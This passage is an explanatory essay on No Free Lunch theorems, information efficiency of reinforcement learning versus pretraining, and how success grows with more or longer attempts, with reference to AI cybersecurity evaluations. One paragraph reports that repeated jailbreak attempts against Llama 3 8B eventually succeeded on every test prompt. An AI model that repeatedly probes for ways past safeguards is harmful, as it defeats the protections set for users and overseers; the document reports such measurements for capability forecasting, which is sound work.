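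If all objective functions are equally likely, every searcher has the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores. Any performance measure calculated from those scores therefore has the same average for every searcher. Even when the goal is a high score, a method that always moves towards higher scores does no better on average than one that moves towards lower scores.

The theorem counts only distinct queries, so repeated queries do not add to the total. It does not account for running time, and it does not apply to methods that use the scoring of partly built solutions.

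### Three candidates and eight problems

The smallest interesting case has three candidates, A, B and C, which each score 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. A fixed searcher tries A, then B, then C. An adaptive searcher starts with C, tries A next if C scores 0 or B next if C scores 1, and then tries the remaining candidate.

| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed searcher sees | Queries to first 1 | Adaptive searcher sees | Queries to first 1 |
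|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none | 0, 0, 0 | none |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Both searchers need 11 queries in total to find a 1 in the seven functions that contain one, an average of 1.57.

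*Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics* (Jansen, 2012) gives a short proof that works for any number of candidates and scores. Anyone who knows a searcher's rule can reconstruct the function from the sequence of scores, because the rule determines the first candidate, the first score determines the second candidate, and so on. Two different functions therefore can't give the same searcher the same sequence. Since there are as many possible sequences as functions, each searcher gets every sequence exactly once across all the functions, as the table shows. Random choices don't change the average, because a searcher that makes them is equivalent to one that picks a fixed rule at random.

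Now suppose we know that scores never fall from A to B to C. Four functions remain, and three of them contain a 1. On those three, the adaptive searcher always finds a 1 in one query, while the fixed searcher needs two on average. On the four functions we removed, the fixed searcher averages 1.25 queries and the adaptive searcher averages two. In total, the adaptive searcher needs three fewer queries than the fixed searcher on the first group and three more on the second, so the differences cancel.

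Two searchers with the same average can still differ in how much they win by on individual functions. The adaptive searcher wins by two queries on one function, while the fixed searcher never wins by more than one. Wolpert and Macready call this a "head-to-head" distinction, and it requires no assumption about which problems are likely. It could matter to someone who cares more about avoiding very bad results than about the average.

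### The shuffling condition

Removing functions doesn't always break the tie. If we keep only the three functions with a single 1, each searcher needs six queries in total. Shuffling the scores of any of these functions among the candidates gives another function in the set. By contrast, if we keep only the functions whose scores never fall from A to C, the set contains 0, 0, 1 but not its shuffled version 0, 1, 0.

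In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that when all functions in a set are equally likely, all searchers tie on every measure of performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that every shuffle of every function in the set is also in the set. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended the result to functions with unequal probabilities. For all searchers to tie, any two functions with the same scores in a different order must be equally likely. In the toy case, the three functions with a single 1 must share one probability and the three with two 1s must share another, while the other two can have any probability.

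In the toy case, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions meet the condition. With ten candidates instead of three, about one set in 10^305 does. But real problems aren't random sets of functions, so these counts don't show whether the condition holds in practice.

Igel and Toussaint consider problems in which some candidates are neighbours, such as recipes that differ by one gram of an ingredient. If the scores of neighbours never differ by the full range of possible scores, the set of functions isn't closed under permutation, because some shuffles put the best score next to the worst. The same is true if every function in the set has fewer local optima than some other arrangement of its scores would have. Most engineering problems probably meet at least one of these conditions.

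Some natural problems do satisfy the condition. In the right-or-wrong version of the hidden-string puzzle, shuffling the candidates only moves the correct answer to another string. If the hidden string is random, all searchers that avoid repeats therefore need the same number of queries on average. Igel and Toussaint give this average as (S + 1)/(n + 1) for S candidates, n of which are acceptable. If 15 strings were acceptable instead of one, the average would fall from about half a million to about 65,536. The match-count version doesn't satisfy the condition, because most shuffles would give neighbouring strings counts that no hidden string could produce.

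Breaking the condition guarantees only that searchers differ on some measure of performance. The difference may be small, or may not show up on the measure a forecaster uses. Igel and Toussaint call this limited guarantee a "Free Appetizer".

### Almost no free lunch

Droste and colleagues accepted that the original no free lunch theorem doesn't describe realistic problems, but in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2001) they proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem that does. They showed that for every function a searcher handles efficiently, there are many related functions on which the same searcher fails.

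Jansen's exact statement applies to any searcher and any function that assigns one of N possible scores to each string of n zeros and ones. There are at least N^(2^(n/3) − 1) altered versions of that function on which the searcher, given 2^(n/3) queries, misses the best string with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n/3).

A counting argument shows why. With 60 positions, the searcher gets 2^20 queries, or about a million. Divide the 2^60 strings into 2^40 blocks of 2^20 strings each. The searcher can enter at most 2^20 blocks, so there must be a block that it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of entering. Give one string in that block a new top score and the others any lower scores. Until the searcher enters the block, it gets the same scores as before, so it behaves the same way and almost certainly misses the new best string.

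Many of the altered functions are almost as simple as the original. Changing a function so that one particular string gets the top score adds only about 60 bits to its description. A realistic example is a program with a secret password that unlocks a hidden feature. Someone who tests it only by running it will probably never find the feature, even if they are very good at finding ordinary bugs. But the theorem shows only that such problems exist, and a forecaster would still need to know how common they are.

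### Why most functions are easy

English argues in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* that random guessing does well on almost every possible function. A function written out as a table of scores is almost always close to random. Fewer than one table in 2^k can be compressed by more than k bits, because there are too few short descriptions. In a random table, good scores are as common as bad ones and are scattered evenly, so any search soon finds good scores.

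In English's example, there are 2^32 candidates, about four billion, and the searcher may try a million of them. All but about 0.0045% of the possible search orders find a candidate in the top 0.001%.

"Easy" here means finding a good candidate rather than the best one. A result in the top one in 100,000 is worth 16.6 bits, and nothing in a random table helps a search find a better one. If only one candidate in 2^40 is dangerous, finding it in such a table still takes about a trillion guesses. Learning is also hard, since the scores already seen don't help predict the rest.

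English points out that Needle functions, the hardest to search, are also among the simplest to describe, so a short description doesn't guarantee an easy search.

### Memory and self-play

Some searchers are better than others on average over all functions, partly because they remember which candidates they have tried. The original theorem doesn't count repeated queries, but they add to a real searcher's total. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that algorithms that revisit candidates break the theorem's conditions. In the right-or-wrong puzzle, for example, forgetting earlier guesses doubles the average number of queries.

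Another exception is self-play, in which a program trains by playing against itself and then sends its best strategy, the champion, to face an opponent. Wolpert and Macready's *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* gives an example with two possible moves, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of 0.5 or 1. The champion's score is its lowest payoff against any reply. Suppose that in training, one reply to the first move paid 0.5 and one reply to the second move paid 1. The first move's lowest payoff is therefore 0.5. The second move's lowest payoff is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, because its other reply is untested, so it averages 0.75. Averaged over every payoff table consistent with its training, a program therefore does better by picking the second move than the first.

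The original theorem doesn't apply here because the champion's final score depends on payoffs the program never saw in training. The choice of training games also affects that score. Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the program can play two training games. Wolpert and Macready's formulas give an average final payoff of 0.432 if it tests both replies to one move, 0.417 if it tests one reply to each move, and 0.333 if it doesn't train.

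### Occam's razor and Wolpert's reply

The usual objection to the original theorem is that the world isn't a random table of scores. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter made this case using Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. They weight each possible problem by the length of the shortest program that produces it, much as Levin search divides its time among programs. A problem that takes 100 bits to describe gets about 2^900 times the weight of one that takes 1,000 bits. They argue that a general preference for simplicity lets a single algorithm succeed on every kind of structured problem.

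In 2023, Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that real data tends to have low complexity and that neural networks are biased toward low complexity too. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that even untrained language models with random parameters tended to produce simple sequences.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that Lattimore and Hutter assume a particular problem distribution and then show that some algorithms suit it, which is consistent with the theorems. He also argues that showing real problems aren't equally likely doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. He supports this by averaging over all possible problem distributions instead of all problems, and finds that the algorithms still tie, so one that beats another on some distributions must do correspondingly worse on the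 rest.

Wolpert applies the same reasoning to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between prediction methods. Cross-validation tests each method on a hidden part of the data and picks the most accurate, while anti-cross-validation picks the least accurate. Without an assumption about the world, neither rule is better at predicting new cases. Wolpert observes that hardly anyone would use anti-cross-validation, and that nobody has formally stated the assumption that makes cross-validation better.

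The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics but differ over how much it matters that the preference for simplicity is an assumption. Forecasters can hardly object to the assumption itself, since they already assume that the world has regularities that will continue. The more practical difficulty is that it doesn't provide a number. In the hidden-string puzzle, the match-count version is far easier to search than the right-or-wrong version, though both take about 20 bits to describe beyond the rules. A forecaster can't use a preference for simple problems to determine which version a real task resembles.

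### The search for a search

If a good search depends on knowledge, finding that knowledge might itself be a search. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) tried to measure how hard that second search is. They treat each way of searching as a probability distribution over the candidates, so the probability it assigns to the target is its chance of success.

In Dembski and Marks's "vertical" theorem, a search is picked at random from these distributions, all of them equally likely. With K candidates, the chance of picking a search that finds the target with probability at least q is (1 − q)^(K − 1). For 16 candidates and a success rate of at least 50%, that chance is one in 32,768, or 15 bits, whereas guessing the target itself takes only four bits. For the hidden string of 20 positions, finding a search that succeeds at least half the time takes 1,048,575 bits, compared with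 20 bits for guessing the string. Dembski and Marks conclude that finding a good search is harder than the original problem, and that the difficulty grows exponentially with the active information required.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on giving every search equal weight. Dembski and Marks justify this with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities we know nothing about. But engineers know something about their problems, and evolution and AI training get feedback as they go. With match counts as feedback, the left-to-right method works out the hidden string after at most 20 answers. It then has a search that is certain to succeed, which a random pick from all the distributions would have no chance of finding.

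Another of their theorems makes the conclusion less alarming by showing that the average of all possible searches is blind search. Someone who picks a search at random and uses it once is therefore exactly as likely to find the target as someone who guesses. The extra bits come from requiring a reliable search before starting.

Dembski and Marks's "horizontal" theorem concerns average active information. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a searcher opens the left box 90% of the time. The search's active information is 0.85 bits if the prize is on the left and −2.32 bits if it is on the right, for an average of −0.74 bits. Dembski and Marks take such negative averages to mean that an unfounded assumption makes a search worse than random. *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012), a blog essay, replies that every strategy has the same average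 chance of success. With K different guesses among N equally likely places, that chance is K/N, or 50% in the two-box example.

The essay also calls the theorem itself wrong. For a single guess, the inequality is right and only the interpretation is wrong, because the average of a logarithm can fall while the average chance of success stays the same. The essay's objection is stronger for several guesses, because the theorem requires targets that don't overlap, and one sequence of guesses can include several targets. The essay also points out that these distributions don't allow for feedback from an objective function, so they don't describe most of the searches that Dembski and Marks use as examples.

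### Efficiency as a fit between searcher and problems

Wolpert and Macready express a searcher's average performance as the sum, over all problems, of the probability of each problem multiplied by the searcher's performance on it. This sum is an inner product, which measures how well two lists of numbers line up. One list describes only the searcher and the other describes only the problem distribution, so an efficiency figure applies to a particular combination of searcher and problem distribution.

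In the toy case, let w be the share of problems in which scores never fall from A to C, ignoring the function with no 1. The adaptive searcher needs an average of 2 − w queries and the fixed searcher needs 1.25 + 0.75w. They tie when w is 3/7, which is the share when all seven functions are equally likely. On a benchmark containing only problems of this kind, the adaptive searcher would be twice as efficient. If only a fifth of real problems were of this kind, the adaptive searcher would average 1.8 queries and the fixed searcher 1.4, so the searcher that did better on the benchmark would be less efficient on real problems.

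Wolpert and Macready therefore call comparisons on a few sample problems "of limited utility". AISI's $168 break-in cost is for one model on one simulated network, and other networks could be much easier or harder. Published speed-ups in self-driving labs also vary widely, though they all come from the same broad field.

Using a long record of success to predict future results also requires an assumption. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design a search algorithm for every problem they are given. Smith's algorithms have usually won. One observer predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones will start winning. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two observers do equally well on new problems, even if Jones's algorithm is only random guessing. Nobody would bet on Jones, but that preference has to rest on a belief about how new problems relate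 to old ones.

A forecast therefore has to name its problem distribution. For software flaws, this means specifying which programs the searcher will face, how they were chosen, and whether the searcher can read their code. The forecaster also needs a reason to expect the measured efficiency to hold on those problems. The best evidence would be a test on a random sample of them. Failing that, the forecaster can check whether efficiency stays steady across groups of problems already tested, and whether the new problems share the features the searcher relies on.

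Attackers can choose their targets, so a success rate averaged over all programs can understate the risk. A model that succeeds against 2% of programs might look harmless by that measure, but someone who can recognise those programs in advance will succeed much more often. The relevant distribution is then the programs attackers would choose, which may differ considerably from a random sample of programs in use.

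### The argument against general AI

People sometimes cite the No Free Lunch theorems as proof that general AI is impossible. They argue that a general AI would have to do well on all problems, and that the theorems show nothing can beat random guessing on all problems.

This argument sets the wrong standard for generality. It would also rule out human intelligence, because humans can't beat random guessing across all possible objective functions either. A general AI needs to do well on the problems that arise in nature and in the lives of people and companies, which are a tiny share of the total. Jansen considers functions that give every string of 40 zeros and ones a score from 0 to 255. Fewer than one in 10^2,000,000,000,000 of them could be written as a Java program of a gigabyte or less. A searcher could therefore do better than every rival on all the problems that anyone will ever pose,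 and do worse on functions too long to write down.

The argument also assumes that the AI can learn only from scores. The theorems therefore don't cover a model that reads a program's code or the mathematical statement it is trying to prove. They also don't limit how much knowledge one system can hold, so a single model could recognise many kinds of problem and use a suitable method for each.

The theorems do limit any AI on problems with no usable structure, such as guessing a truly random password.

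## How much a model learns per unit of training compute

A searcher that suits its problems needs few queries, but acquiring the knowledge that makes it suit them also takes compute. AI developers use that compute in advance, to train the model. Counting only the queries a finished model uses can therefore leave out most of the compute the search required.

### Sharing one training run

Suppose each puzzle in a series hides a 20-bit string, and each query tests one guess and returns only right or wrong. The first ten bits are the same in every puzzle, and the last ten are random. A searcher who knows this, but not what the first ten bits are, can train by solving one practice puzzle, which takes 524,288.5 queries on average. After that, each puzzle has only 1,024 possible answers and takes 512.5 queries on average.

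| Puzzles that share the training | Queries per puzzle, including training | Bits beyond blind search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,801 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 52,941 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,037 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 513 | 11.0 |

Counting only the queries made at the time of use would give 11.0 bits in every row. With ten puzzles, this overstates the speed-up about a hundredfold.

Someone who downloads a finished model counts only the 512.5 queries, but a developer deciding whether to train it also has to count the practice puzzle.

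### Samples per FLOP and bits per sample

The knowledge a training run can supply depends on how much information the model receives for each operation. That rate is the product of two others:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A sample here is any model output that is graded during training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of an existing text and receives the actual token, so every token is a sample. In reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers, the model writes a complete attempt and a verifier marks it pass or fail, so the whole attempt is one sample. If attempts are 10,000 tokens long and each token takes the same compute in both kinds of training, RL gets one ten-thousandth as many samples per FLOP.

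The bits per sample depend on p, the probability that the model gives the right answer. Seeing the right answer supplies log2(1/p) bits. A pass-or-fail mark supplies, on average, the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

| Chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass-or-fail mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.01 |
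| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A right-or-wrong mark supplies a full bit of information on average only when the model succeeds half the time. A model that almost always fails learns little from failing again, just as a wrong guess reveals almost nothing in the right-or-wrong puzzle. The mark's entropy also falls as the success rate rises above 50%, and at 99% it is 0.08 bits, the same as at 1%.

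A model often learns nothing from problems it rarely solves. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) have a model attempt each problem 16 times, then subtract the average reward of the 16 attempts from the reward for each one. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens 85% of the time at a 1% success rate and almost never at 50%.

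A mark also hides the reason for a failure. As *STRIDE* (2026) points out, attempts with completely different errors can get the same mark.

### Ord's estimate of the gap

Ord quantified this comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Language models choose among roughly 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and also using the preceding text reduces it to about 3 bits for most of training. As a check, Ord assumed that GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters, which hold 3 × 10^13 bits, and was trained on about 10^13 tokens, which gives it capacity for 3 bits per token.

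For RL, Ord started from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose first version used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition. Training on attempts of that length supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. For programming tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guessed a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than one bit per million tokens. These rates are about 30,000 and 3 million times lower than 3 bits per token. Ord himself says RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

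The total amounts of feedback are just as lopsided. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model. At one bit per attempt, that is less than a megabyte of feedback. At 3 bits per token, GPT-4's training data comes to nearly four terabytes.

Ord described these figures as upper limits. A model may not absorb all the information it receives, and much of that information is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. His best guess was that RL can still teach a narrow skill in great depth, but that models trained this way would gain fewer abilities outside the areas their developers targeted.

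### What 26 bytes can change

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, accepts that RL provides fewer bits than pretraining but argues that those bits are more useful for a given task. Most of what a model learns in pretraining helps it predict words that don't affect whether it completes the task, while every bit from RL concerns success. The post is labeled speculative, but it offers some evidence. Models trained to imitate their own successful attempts improve less in practice than models trained with RL, even though imitation gives a signal at every token.

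In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a useful update can be. They froze a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained 13 additional numbers (26 bytes), which adjust the model through fixed matrices. RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%. The RL run used 90,000 attempts, so up to 90,000 bits of feedback went into an update of 208 bits.

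The 15-point gain may be overstated, because the paper also quotes other researchers' tests in which the untrained model scored 88.2%. The average over six mathematics tests is better evidence. Training the 13 numbers raised that average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

Twenty-six bytes can't store much mathematics, so the update must mainly have helped the model use what it had already learned. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems. Similarly, the one-bit key gave an operator control of a 1,000-bit display only because someone had already built the machine.

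A bit of RL feedback therefore helps a lot when a model can nearly do the task, and very little when the model isn't close. RL couldn't teach a model language from scratch, even according to the blog post that defends it. We can't use bits per FLOP to rank the two kinds of training, because the ratio doesn't account for what the model already knows.

### RL compare with inference

Comparing performance directly avoids the question of how useful each bit is. Ord does this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using two of OpenAI's charts of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on AIME as compute increased. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

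The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concluded that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. A later chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Taken literally, the RL slopes imply that a rise from 20% to 80% needs about 4,300 times as much compute on the first chart and 7,400 times as much on the later one, so 10,000 is a round figure.

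Ord also compared whole models. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, as his rule predicts. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other tests. That fits the rule if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, which Ord assumed but couldn't confirm.

He then combined his rule with two older estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. By this estimate, a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL compute. This figure is much less reliable, because the errors in two rough relationships multiply. Ord thought that RL compute had already grown about a million-fold, but had at most doubled total training costs because it started from almost nothing. Another million-fold increase would multiply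 the total cost by about a million. He expected RL to produce perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5, followed by greater reliance on inference, which users pay for each time they use a model.

AI capabilities have improved a lot since then, as the break-ins at the simulated Zero Energy network show. But those results don't separate the effect of RL compute from the effects of better algorithms, more pretraining or longer runs.

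Even on Ord's figures, a lot of RL can be worth paying for if the model will be used heavily. Under his rule, four times as much RL compute halves the inference needed for the same performance. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on RL and its users need $1 billion of inference. Raising the RL budget to $40 million would cut the inference bill to $500 million. If the rule kept holding, the lowest combined cost of RL and inference would be about $407 million, with $136 million of it spent on RL.

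### Shifting a curve and flattening it

Ord wrote that the poor returns to RL fit with how little information it supplies. But a constant shortage of information would not flatten the curve. Suppose a score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in compute C:

score = a + b log10 C

If a second method extracts only 1/k as much information per operation, it behaves as if it had C/k operations:

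score = a + b log10(C/k) = (a − b log10 k) + b log10 C

The second method needs k times as much compute to reach any given score, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds b points. On a logarithmic chart, its line lies to the right of the first method's and has the same slope.

A flatter line requires efficiency to fall as training continues, and one likely reason it falls is that attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts made so far, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many attempts, which halves the slope. Ord's figures imply that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, so longer attempts could account for much of the difference but not all. Developers can limit the length of attempts, or keep the model's success rate near 50%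 by choosing harder problems as it improves.

### Epoch AI's reply

The research organisation Epoch AI replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that, on tasks a model can already solve, extra inference often achieves more than the same increase in RL compute. However, it considers the 10,000-fold figure uncertain because Ord took slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on their scales. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the training budget.

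Epoch AI adds that the slope depends on the algorithm, citing the experiments by Khatri and colleagues. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) − R0 = (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute that delivers half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Under this formula, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, which is about 10,000 times if B is 0.3 and 100 times if B is 0.6. Doubling the steepness would therefore remove the whole difference that Ord found between RL and inference. According to Epoch AI, the best method in these experiments had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method, though the experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3.

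Methods also differ in their ceilings. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. With a stable method, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. A forecaster can reasonably extend such a curve for the same model, method and kind of problem, but no measured slope, including Ord's, applies to RL in general.

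Epoch AI's other objection is that although users pay for inference every time, the price of a fixed level of performance falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, reaching about 27% took 43 million output tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. The later model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price generally falls five- to tenfold a year. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models that copy larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

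### Feedback worth more than one bit

RL can use richer feedback than a single mark per attempt. Verifiers can give partial credit, although Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Written comments contain much more information. *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, from the Stanford AI Lab, describes research agents that work for 5 to 30 minutes and leave detailed records of their errors, which standard RL compresses into one number.

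The clearest measured gain comes from a method in which a stronger model, the teacher, grades every token that a weaker model writes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* quotes results from Qwen's developers, who compared this method with RL on a model that scored 55% on AIME. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while the teacher's grades raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Those 1,800 hours exclude the compute used to train the teacher, and the method needs a teacher that can already do the task. It is therefore much more useful for spreading an existing capability with little compute than for reaching a new one.

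### Measurements from 2026

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how pretraining and RL work together. They pretrained small models on human chess games, then used RL on chess puzzles with checkable answers. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the better it solved puzzles after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in RL compute, so the slope of an RL curve depends partly on the pretraining before it.

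They also looked for the best split of a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A formula fitted to all the runs puts the best share at about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. If value depended only on the number of bits, the best share for RL would be close to zero. But these models are tiny, and their attempts are probably much shorter than those of a modern AI agent, so the gap in bits between pretraining and RL is smaller too. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same link between pretraining and RL gains in mathematics, but the researchers didn't test the best split there.

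Ord's guess about breadth has mixed support. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. RL improved both at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Training the Gemma model to imitate worked solutions, which supplies a signal at every token, made it worse at everything they tested outside mathematics. This suggests the breadth of pretraining comes more from the variety of its text than from the number of bits.

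In the same experiments, curves fitted early in RL training predicted later performance better in some subjects than in others. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that returns to RL depend on the starting model and the difficulty of the problems, as well as total compute. A curve measured on mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how quickly RL would improve a model's ability to find software flaws.

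## Measured returns to more attempts and longer runs

Users can get more from a trained model by running more attempts at a task, or longer ones. When success is rare, doubling the number of attempts in a blind search should roughly double the chance of success. Results on real sets of tasks usually fall short of this benchmark, mainly because some tasks are much harder than others.

### Many attempts at tasks of mixed difficulty

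As with repeated blind guesses, k independent attempts at a task succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance for a single attempt. Each task has its own p, and the success rate for the whole set is

pass@k = E[1 − (1 − p)^k]

where E is the average over the tasks. In an invented set, p is 50% for 40% of the tasks, 1% for another 30%, and 0.01% for the rest. A single attempt then succeeds 20.3% of the time on average. The table compares this set with one in which p is 20.3% for every task.

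| Attempts per task | Solved, mixed difficulty | Solved, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| 10 | 42.9% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 59.3% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 72.9% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 89.0% | almost 100% |

The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, leaving only the hard ones. If 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task have all failed, the next has a 0.28% chance of success, compared with 20.3% for the first attempt. Each tenfold increase in attempts still adds 14 to 23 percentage points to the share of tasks solved, but the last increase in the table takes 9,000 more attempts at every task.

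In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models that are now old, and counted a problem as solved if any sample was right. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competition programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had the same 0.02% chance of being solved by each sample, it would have solved about 86% with 10,000. On real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

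Repeated attempts with a cheap model can also solve more problems than one attempt with an expensive model, at a lower total cost. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bug reports, compared with 24.0% for one attempt with GPT-4o and 26.7% for one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five attempts together cost less than a third as much as one attempt with either of the other models.

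These gains depend on having a verifier to pick out the right answers. On a set of mathematics word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples per problem, and for 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues chose answers without an answer key, using majority votes and models trained to score answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems solved.

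### Why power laws appear

On many sets of tasks, success follows a power law in the number of attempts:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to one model on one set of tasks. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the share of tasks left unsolved. The pattern is surprising because on any single task the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

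Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to the nearly impossible tasks. Let p be a model's chance of solving a task in one attempt. With k attempts, the model almost always solves tasks with p well above 1/k and almost never solves tasks with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If the share of tasks with p below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, the unsolved share is proportional to k^(−b). They proved that a distribution of p with this shape near zero always produces a power law and, under mild conditions, is the only kind that does.

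The exponent b determines how many more attempts it takes to halve the unsolved share. If b is 1, as it is when p is spread evenly from zero upwards, it takes twice as many. If b is 0.3, it takes about ten times as many.

The success rate over repeated attempts doesn't follow a power law if the set of tasks lacks a tail of nearly impossible ones. In one dataset that Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed, researchers had made repeated attempts to get past models' safeguards on 159 test prompts. For Llama 3 8B, every prompt worked within the allowed number of attempts, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

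The tail is also the hardest part to measure. In 100 attempts per task, a task with p of one in 10,000 nearly always looks the same as an impossible one. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the single-attempt success rates, including the number of tasks with no successes, and calculate pass@k from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this cut the error about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the success curve. The older method would need 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to match its accuracy. The new method still depends on the tail keeping the same shape below the lowest observed rates. Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models solved none of the competition programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, which leaves open whether p was tiny or zero.

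### Longer runs

An agent can learn from its failures during a longer run, but not across independent attempts. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, reports tests that AISI and Irregular ran on private sets of cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Both condensed the older parts of each agent's record so the agent could continue after filling its working memory.

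In AISI's tests, models' success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, and could make use of 10 to 50 times the budgets evaluators typically allowed.

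AISI illustrates what this means for risk assessment with the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles 4.6 times between those two points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points on average. If this trend continued, gaining another 5.4 points would take 50 million more tokens per attempt.

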